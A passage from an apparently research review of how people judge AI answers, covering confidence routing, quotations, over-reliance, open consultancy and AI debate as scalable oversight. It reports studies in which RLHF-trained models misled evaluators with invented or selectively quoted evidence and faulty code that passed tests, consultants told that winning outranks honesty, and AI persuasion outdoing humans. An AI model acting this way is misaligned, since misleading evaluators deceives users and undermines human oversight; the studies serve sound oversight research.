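The overall gain from quotations has a p-value of 0.023, which means that a gain this large would appear by chance about once in 43 experiments if quotations had no effect. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. Quotations did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of help, the verdict with confidence and the opposed fact-checks. The evidence that quotations helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped more than reasoning did.

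The distinction between misleading and harmless help is also less sharp than the table suggests. Three arrangements (the verdict alone, and reasoning without verdicts, with or without confidence) produced drops in accuracy on the AI's mistakes that missed statistical significance, at least one of them narrowly. The largest of these drops was nearly as large as the one for the verdict with confidence, which counted as over-reliance. For quotations, the estimate on the AI's mistakes is based on about 111 sentences, with a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, so a small loss is still possible.

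Scoring over-reliance by the AI's final verdict is a particular problem here, because annotators who saw only quotations never saw that verdict. The 64.0% may partly reflect how well they used sound evidence that the AI had misread. An annotator misled by a bad quotation would not count as over-relying if the AI's verdict on that sentence happened to be right.

Warren and colleagues offer only indirect support for showing evidence without a verdict. In their experiment, people who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, and people who trusted it more tended to use the explanations. But every screen included a verdict, so the experiment could not test the effect of removing it.

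### Evidence and routing together

Individual labels on the hard sentences were still unreliable even with quotations, so the researchers ran another round with 264 people, who worked with search results and quotations, to collect enough labels for majority voting. On the 280 sentences, individual accuracy was 75.1% and majority accuracy was 84.5%. With the AI's labels for the other 1,638 sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, the best result in the study. Routing to unassisted people had reached 89.3%, and the difference was statistically significant.

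The extra two points may not all be due to the quotations. To have enough annotators, the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, and they compared it with labels from the first round, when the task was new. The assisted annotators therefore had more practice, which Jain and colleagues recognise may explain part of the high score. The experiment that produced the 73.3% is better evidence about quotations, because its groups worked over the same period and nobody belonged to more than one of them.

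### After practice

A third wave made the comparison between assisted and unassisted annotators fairer. Its participants came from the same pool, and by then they had done more fact-checking for this study and for other teams. An average of 471 people took part in each of four experiments, and between them they covered all 1,918 sentences.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted annotators had an individual accuracy of 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the experiment with ten groups. This was slightly higher than the 73.3% that less practised people had reached with quotations.

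Quotations no longer produced a significant gain. The full fact-check, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now did harm on average, and individual accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence score, the same fact-check made no significant difference. When the researchers combined each group's majority labels with the AI's by routing, the results were close together:

| Help for the people who received the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
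|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The advantage of quotations over no help was now 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences. All four figures are below the 91.3% from the previous round, possibly because the vote on each sentence used fewer labels, about 3.6.

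The simplest explanation is that after dozens of sentences, people had learned to find relevant passages themselves and no longer needed the quotations. Newcomers may not know what to search for or which page to believe, so a short list of passages helps them. The verdicts remain as persuasive as before, but following them reduces experienced people's accuracy more, because their own judgement is now better than the AI's by a wider margin.

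The bonus experiment suggests a similar pattern. When offered a bonus, annotators without help scored 68.9% on the uncertain sentences and those with quotations scored 72.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the bonus, the gap had been six points. More effort and more practice both seem to reduce how much quotations help, although neither experiment was designed to test this.

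Practice may not explain all of the improvement. People who kept returning may have been better at the task, or more interested in it, than those who left. People could also take part in more than one of the final experiments, which all used the same sentences, so some may have already seen a sentence or the AI's evidence about it. An experiment that followed the same people on new sentences could separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a form of help that works in a labelling project's pilot with new recruits may be useless or harmful once the annotators are experienced, and the people running the project will notice only if some annotators continue to work without it.

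Better AI would also change the results. The rater used a model from 2024, so its 87.7% accuracy is a poor guide to what current systems can do. As AI raters improve, people may outperform them on fewer sentences, and both terms in the formula for the gain from routing will shrink. The findings on how people respond to verdicts and quotations are more likely to hold, though only for annotators with similar experience.

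### How unusual complementarity is

People and AI working together seldom perform better than both people alone and AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from spotting fake reviews to medical diagnosis. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

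The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular project.

A large part of the variation depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, combining them improved on both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

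| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are bad at the task can't tell good advice from bad, so they replace some of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones.

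This helps to explain why routing worked in the DeepMind study. The AI was better than people over the full set, and in that situation combining the two usually does worse than the AI alone. Routing gave people the final say only on the sentences where they were better. But being better than the AI did not make people good at judging its advice. Unassisted individuals beat the AI by about seven points on those sentences, similar to the gap for birds, yet seeing its reasoning and verdicts did not help them significantly. The AI's errors may be harder to spot on sentences that divided its own attempts almost equally than with birds, where a bird watcher may recognise at a glance that it has named the wrong species.

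Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 106 experiments, which fits the DeepMind results reasonably well. But both findings are averages, in which large effects in opposite directions can cancel out, like the gains and losses from reasoning with verdicts.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working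 alone.

AI agents found the papers for this second review, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another company check further samples. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions at one stage and 83% at the next, and found no wrong figures at the third. The researchers caution that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so the results need a larger human audit before anyone relies on them heavily.

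Both reviews point towards dividing the work between people and AI instead of having each make the whole decision. In the 2024 review, more than 95% of the systems had a person decide after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance. The later review by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts, but these experiments may have differed in other ways.

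The DeepMind study divided the work between people and AI in two ways. Routing by AI confidence gave some sentences to the AI and the rest to people. Hiding the verdict left the AI to search for evidence and the annotator to judge it. Routing still helped after practice, when unassisted people and the AI together reached 90.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Hiding the verdict helped only while the annotators were relatively new to the task.

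## Researching a claim after seeing the AI's answer

Annotators who check an AI's answers, such as a chatbot's replies, have to read each answer before researching it, so a project can't hide the answers from them. In several of the experiments described so far, people spent only a few minutes on each item. With more time and a search engine, they might catch mistakes that a quick reading misses.

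### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 UK freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that few people have learned. Experts wrote or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

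Participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from other AI systems, they moved it a final time. The researchers told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). This set-up, in which an AI defends the answer it would choose itself, is called open consultancy. It is the baseline that debate between two AI systems needs to outperform.

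Half the participants also saw six guidelines, questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer. One Lojban item was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku* and rejected the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Its first two guidelines were to look up those two words.

Participants with guidelines were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. The difference could be due to chance, but with groups this large, the guidelines are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than one or two percentage points. Participants did up to 16 hours of research each, but neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying all of GPT-4's answers.

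The extended 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* also reports on ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the answers, with a standard deviation of about six questions rather than two or three. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small for a firm comparison and was not randomly assigned, but the scores of people who saw the AI's answers would cluster like this if most of them mainly followed those answers.

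Independent research could also be more useful than its accuracy suggests. If a researcher is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about six questions in ten, and the answers they agree on will be right 89% of the time. The project can then concentrate on the questions where they disagree. If the researcher starts from the AI's answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

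### How research can support a wrong answer

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. This happened even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and even in a second wave of the experiment that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. The participants' written accounts suggest how the process works:

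1. The AI's answer determines what the participant looks up. One person with a question on the law of evidence "relied heavily on the guidance of the A.I suggestions".
2. The search supports part of the answer, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. This participant concluded that the evidence met the conditions for several exceptions to the hearsay rule, which normally keeps second-hand statements out of court.
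3. The participant treats the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. The same person "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B", which was the correct answer. Another found nothing that disputed the AI and decided that it must be right.
4. Confidence rises, although nothing the participant found favoured one option over the other.

Some rise in confidence is reasonable when a researcher finds nothing that contradicts an answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and she researches each one. She finds a contradiction for ten of the 25 wrong answers and, misleadingly, for three of the right ones. Of the 87 answers without a contradiction, 72 are right, so she should raise her confidence in those from 75% to 83%. She should lower it to 23% for the other 13, because only three of them are right. Her average confidence in the 25 wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 59%.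 Different figures would change the size of this fall but not its direction. If people weigh what they find correctly, research should on average make them less confident in wrong answers, but these participants became more confident.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers chose the quotations as clear examples and did not report how many participants reasoned this way. Some may have deferred to the AI. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because AI is right more often than not. Deference would explain why someone was confident in the AI's answer, but not why they became more confident after research. GPT-4 may also have tended to fail on questions where the easily found sources would mislead anyone. To separate this from the effect of seeing the AI's answer first, the researchers would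 have needed to randomly assign some people to do the research without seeing it.

Participants showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between the first and last slider settings, the odds that people without guidelines gave to the AI's answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. However, they usually still did not reject its wrong answers.

#### Why the guidelines didn't help

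The guidelines could have directed people towards evidence against the AI's answer. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that an average of 39% of the six guidelines would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Among the guidelines GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the average was still only 55%. Each question had at least one useful guideline, but a participant could easily spend the 20 minutes on the others. GPT-4 had produced both the wrong answers and the guidelines, so a gap in its knowledge could affect both. A newer model might write better guidelines.

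People with guidelines moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without them, but not as far towards its right answers. The guidelines seem to have made people a little more doubtful of correct answers without helping them catch mistakes. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with guidelines did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. There was no significant difference in the second wave, when participants could earn the bonus and could stop once they felt further research wouldn't help. With only 39 people in that wave, it is hard to tell whether these changes mattered.

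### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

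| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, depending on how the researchers prompted it | 57.2–65.6% | 59.2–66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the AI clearly outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, a result called complementarity. However, the figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each of the two tasks because these two people had done far better without help (84% and 89%) than the other participants or the AI. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the assistant, which annotators usually can't do.

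Participants described several ways of questioning the AI, such as asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or asking about each option separately. Bowman and colleagues thought these methods had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed a similar pattern, with an average of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

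Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answer to the rest.

Suppose someone has 100 two-option questions. She feels sure about 40 and is right on 36 of those. She guesses the other 60 and gets 30 right, so she scores 66% alone. With an AI, she keeps her own answers to the 40 and copies the AI's answers to the other 60. The table is for an AI that is equally accurate on both sets of questions.

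| AI's accuracy alone | Correct answers of her own | Correct answers copied from the AI | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 36 | 72% |
| 75% | 36 | 45 | 81% |
| 90% | 36 | 54 | 90% |
| 95% | 36 | 57 | 93% |

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she reaches 81% accuracy, which is higher than either she or the AI achieves alone, without assessing any of the AI's answers. This works like confidence-based routing, except that who answers depends on her own confidence.

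Her gain over the AI shrinks as the AI improves. When the AI is 90% accurate, it matches her accuracy on the questions she feels sure about, so keeping her own answers adds nothing. At 95%, keeping them lowers her overall accuracy by two points.

The strategy also doesn't protect her from the AI's mistakes when she defers to it. Because the AI is 75% accurate, 15 of the 60 answers she copies are wrong, and she would have got about half of those right by guessing. She is therefore over-relying on the AI, even though her overall accuracy has improved.

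The message counts don't prove that Bowman and colleagues' participants used this strategy. People probably ask the AI more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, however carefully they question it. The reanalysis therefore offers another possible explanation for the gain on MMLU but doesn't show that questioning was useless.

It also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody could already know the unfamiliar story and the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants often asked the AI for a quotation containing the answer, then compared it with the text. Unlike the freelancers researching surgery or law, they had a single source that was certain to contain the relevant evidence.

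#### The same idea with harder questions

Before their main study, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 crowdworkers to chat with GPT-3.5 about four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. The researchers gave participants advice based on the questioning methods from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, but did not ask them to search online. GPT-3.5's own answers, recorded in advance, were right on three of each person's four questions.

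Before the chat, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so answering from their own knowledge could not help much. Those who only chatted with the AI reached 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its recorded answers.

The other half first read GPT-3.5's arguments for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. They reached 73% accuracy, not significantly different from the AI's 75%. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people's accuracy improved from their first answer to their final one. People who read them did better on questions where the AI's recorded answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Si and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with contrastive explanations, but their participants were less accurate when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such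 drop in accuracy, although the people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

Of the 192 cases in which GPT-3.5's recorded answer was wrong, participants answered correctly in 72. In 20 of these, the AI supported the correct answer during the chat, so participants could have been right just by following it. In another 40, they got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Some people were therefore checking the AI and not just deferring to it, but they relied heavily on its contradictions, and a consistently wrong model would have given them fewer clues.

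### How an answer's style affects evaluators

People also respond to how an answer sounds. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to compare the crowdworkers' marks with a more careful, though not entirely neutral, standard.

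Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers marked more. A separate group's ratings of overall quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). It's unclear from this correlation alone whether a confident tone raised the ratings or better answers also sounded more confident.

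Training a model on such ratings may teach it to sound right instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would rate highly. A second model usually predicts the ratings. Evaluators judged answers from models before and after this training. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long QuALITY story, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests.

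| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward based on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. Evaluators put in at least as much effort afterwards, spending the full three minutes on the stories and slightly longer than before on the programs. But the trained models' wrong answers had fewer obvious faults. Their arguments contradicted themselves less, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Some wrong answers quoted real but selective passages from the story, so an evaluator who looked up the quotation would have found it. Faulty programs often passed all the tests the evaluators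 wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems with the training. The model had seen only the opening of each QuALITY story, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The second model, which provided the reward, had seen none of the story. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but was unlikely to reward correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues retested the version based on general preferences, using full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

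This greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF taught the models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study's human evaluation, and their criticism does not undermine its result. Evaluators with the same source and time limit accepted many more wrong answers when those answers came with more convincing arguments.

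## Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

Participants who researched GPT-4's answers heard the case for only one option. In a debate, two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers, and a person called the judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

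Debate should make blind deference harder because the judge sees two answers and can't copy both. It also gives each AI a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the strawberry example, an AI arguing for "Inaccurate" would probably have opened with the range of 5 to 50 mg. The assumption behind the proposal is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the side with the right answer should have an advantage.

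An annotator who judges a debate can still defer to one of the AIs, by siding with whichever writes better or agrees with her. Debate also presents her with a case for the wrong answer on every claim. If an AI is right about 90 claims in 100, she sees ten arguments for a wrong answer when she reads its verdicts, but 100 when she judges debates on the same claims.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge can question the consultant but doesn't hear from an opponent. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right about 50% of the time, so deference greatly lowers a judge's score in this comparison. In Recchia and colleagues' open consultancy, by contrast, a judge who always believed GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

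### A debate about masks

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a three-round debate format. One of the claims debated was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The arguments below are invented, but the steps match the experiment.

1. The judge gives a first answer and her confidence in it. She believes that masks work, takes the claim for an attack on them and answers "false", with 60% confidence.
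2. In the first round, the AI arguing for "true" cites a laboratory test in which surgical masks stopped more particles than cotton ones. The AI arguing for "false" cites an article on how well several layers of cloth can filter. The judge has to write a comment or question, and asks whether anyone tested both kinds of mask in the same way.
3. In the second round, each AI answers the other. The first points out that the article on layered cloth contains no comparison with surgical masks. The second replies that surgical masks often leak at the sides, so fit matters more than material.
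4. In the third round, both make their closing arguments. The judge notices that the AI arguing for "false" has still not cited a direct comparison.
5. She changes her answer to "true", with 80% confidence, and explains why.

If the AI arguing for "false" had been her only adviser, she would have read about layers and fit, and both points might have been accurate. But she would have had to notice the missing comparison herself, whereas in the debate the other AI pointed it out. A judge who found the point about fit more persuasive could still have read the same debate and reached the wrong answer.

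### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate helps people who already hold strong views. They chose 68 judges from 650 people surveyed. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Experts based the gold labels for the 121 claims on scientific articles.

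OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the wrong answers. The consultant's instructions included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Judges saw the arguments and citations but not the sources themselves. There were 448 usable sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

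| Judges | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's "+15.2%" benefit for mainstream judges is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate itself raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, almost the same as the 7 points that sceptics gained. The difference is large mainly because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy.

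For sceptics, the gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A test of whether debate's advantage differed between sceptics and people with mainstream views was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that judges did better overall after debate than after consultancy, but only weak evidence that this advantage was larger for people with mainstream views.

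Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

*Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²*

The score is the squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, a heavy penalty for misplaced certainty. Someone who always stated 50% would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser, their scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have done better by always stating 50%.

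#### How judges treated a wrong consultant

The consultancy results include the judge's first answer and the side the consultant took, so they can be used to calculate the two measures of reliance from two-stage experiments. In 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one. Judges switched in 62 of these, for a RAIR of 74.7%. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept their answer in only 69 of these, for an RSR of 49.3%.

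Mainstream judges were more easily swayed than sceptics, with an RSR of 39.5% compared with 60.9%. People who distrust official health advice may also distrust a chatbot that cites it, but the experiment didn't test this.

These losses are over-reliance in the strict sense. Across all sessions where the consultant was wrong, accuracy fell from 61% before the conversation to 37% after it. Where the consultant was right, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%.

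RAIR and RSR don't apply to debate, because there is no single AI answer to follow or reject. But the published percentages show how often judges changed their answers for better or worse:

| | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 15% | 45% |
| Consultancy | 31% | 46% |

Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right. It did not correct more mistakes. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, while sceptics showed no significant difference between the two. The protection was greatest for people who were unsure to begin with. Judges abandoned 11.8% of their low-confidence right answers after a debate and 40.7% after consultancy.

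This pattern fits the idea that an opponent weakens bad arguments. An analysis that used two AI models to classify the arguments also fits this idea. In that analysis, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants.

#### Reasons for caution

All 68 judges did consultancy first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and, on average, probably more careful. Their accuracy before hearing from the AI was only 1.8 points higher, which is somewhat reassuring, but careful judges may differ from careless ones mainly in how they treat arguments. The researchers could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to debate or consultancy.

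The sources may also have helped the side that was right. Rahman and colleagues found factual pages easily, but often had to search unreliable sites for pages that supported the wrong answer, so a judge who noticed where a citation came from would have had a clue. Annotators can't count on that clue, because an AI can also reach a wrong verdict by misreading a respectable source.

The figures above come from the June 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which only AI judges assessed climate claims. The final version, published at the NeurIPS conference, adds people's judgements of those claims. According to its abstract, debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the 4% is presumably for climate, which suggests that the benefit depends on the subject.

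### Earlier debates about hidden texts

In earlier experiments, the debaters had information that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), they debated questions about stories. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote. This setup stands in for the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind, where the AI knows things its supervisor does not.

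When people played the debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was 92.5%, because some questions remained doubtful even with the full text. Accuracy varied a great deal between judges, and the two best judged a combined 36 debates without a mistake.

When AI systems argued instead of people, the difference disappeared: judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. The AI debaters used less than half as many quotations as people did, and 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, which made them less dangerous. Both weaknesses were observed in models from 2023, and judges might not do as well with more persuasive consultants.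 In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted far more wrong answers once the arguments for them improved.

A few months later, AI debaters did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the text from the judges. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and selected the most persuasive. Human judges were up to 88% accurate, and did better with debate than with consultancy or no debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness is a risk whenever the adviser is wrong, but in a debate both sides become more persuasive, and the result suggests that the side with the right answer gained more.

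Hiding the text from the judge makes for a clean experiment, but it also favours debate. The judge can't look anything up, so any quotation is new information. A quotation from a story also settles many questions outright, because the story is the only authority on what happens in it. No single source has that authority over claims about masks or vitamins, and annotators can usually search the web.

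### Newer debaters and unfamiliar topics

The most recent test with human judges used a much stronger model and no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that the policy supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to choose the false statement.

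The researchers recruited people so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Each person judged only one session, which avoided the practice effects in Rahman and colleagues' study. In the debates, each side made three arguments of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but showed no clear change with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This pattern resembles the COVID-19 results, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The difference in final accuracy, about nine points, could also easily be due to chance if each group had 80 to 90 people, as the percentages imply.

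A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than tossing a coin. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from somewhat below 50%, which is a real improvement but would not produce usable labels. Majority voting helped a little more. The combined answers of small groups were right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before it.

Judges' confidence after a debate was more useful. Across this experiment's debates, including those that groups later discussed, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, rising to 74% when they were at least 75% confident. Michael and colleagues had found a smaller rise, from 84% to 88%, for judges who were at least 95% confident. A project that used debate could keep the confident answers and get another opinion on the rest.

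Results from AI judges vary between experiments and differ from the results for people. Khan and colleagues found that people judged debates better than AI models did. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate than people (78.5% compared with 70.1%) when it received the background and beliefs of individual participants. In Carro and colleagues' study, AI judges without assigned beliefs were far more accurate than people before the debate, at about 85% or higher for the commercial models, and debate significantly improved only one of five. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for testing debate on the annotators who will use it.

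### Persuasion without accuracy

Debate relies on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones, at least once an opponent has replied. A large study of persuasion gives some reason to doubt this. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again.

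AI systems changed people's opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI was still more persuasive after the debaters had been coached with it. But when it had to write messages of about 50 words and wait as long as a person would take to type them, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

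The number of checkable facts in a conversation seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

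This evidence applies more directly to consultancy than to debate, because each participant talked to one persuader, with nobody to dispute the claims. The questions were about policy, such as what the UK government should do, and had no right answers, so the study can't show how often persuasion would produce a wrong label. Someone whose agreement rises by 13 points may not have changed sides, although 48% of those who opposed the position before talking to the AI supported it afterwards.

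The results still matter for the design of a debate. If people respond to the number of facts without noticing which are false, a judge has little protection against a false argument unless the other AI exposes it. Equal word limits, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, should at least prevent either side from winning just by saying more. A strict word limit on a single AI adviser would probably reduce the harm from wrong answers, but it would also make right answers less persuasive.

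When the researchers contacted some of the participants again five to ten months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it doesn't help with labelling, because annotators submit their answers within minutes of reading the argument.

### Why the results conflict

Debate looks valuable in some experiments and useless in others partly because researchers compare it with different alternatives. Its clearest advantage is over a consultant who is wrong half the time. In practice, people usually consult an AI that gives the answer it considers best. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. But the model may be right far more than half the time, in which case deferring to it leads to far fewer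 errors.

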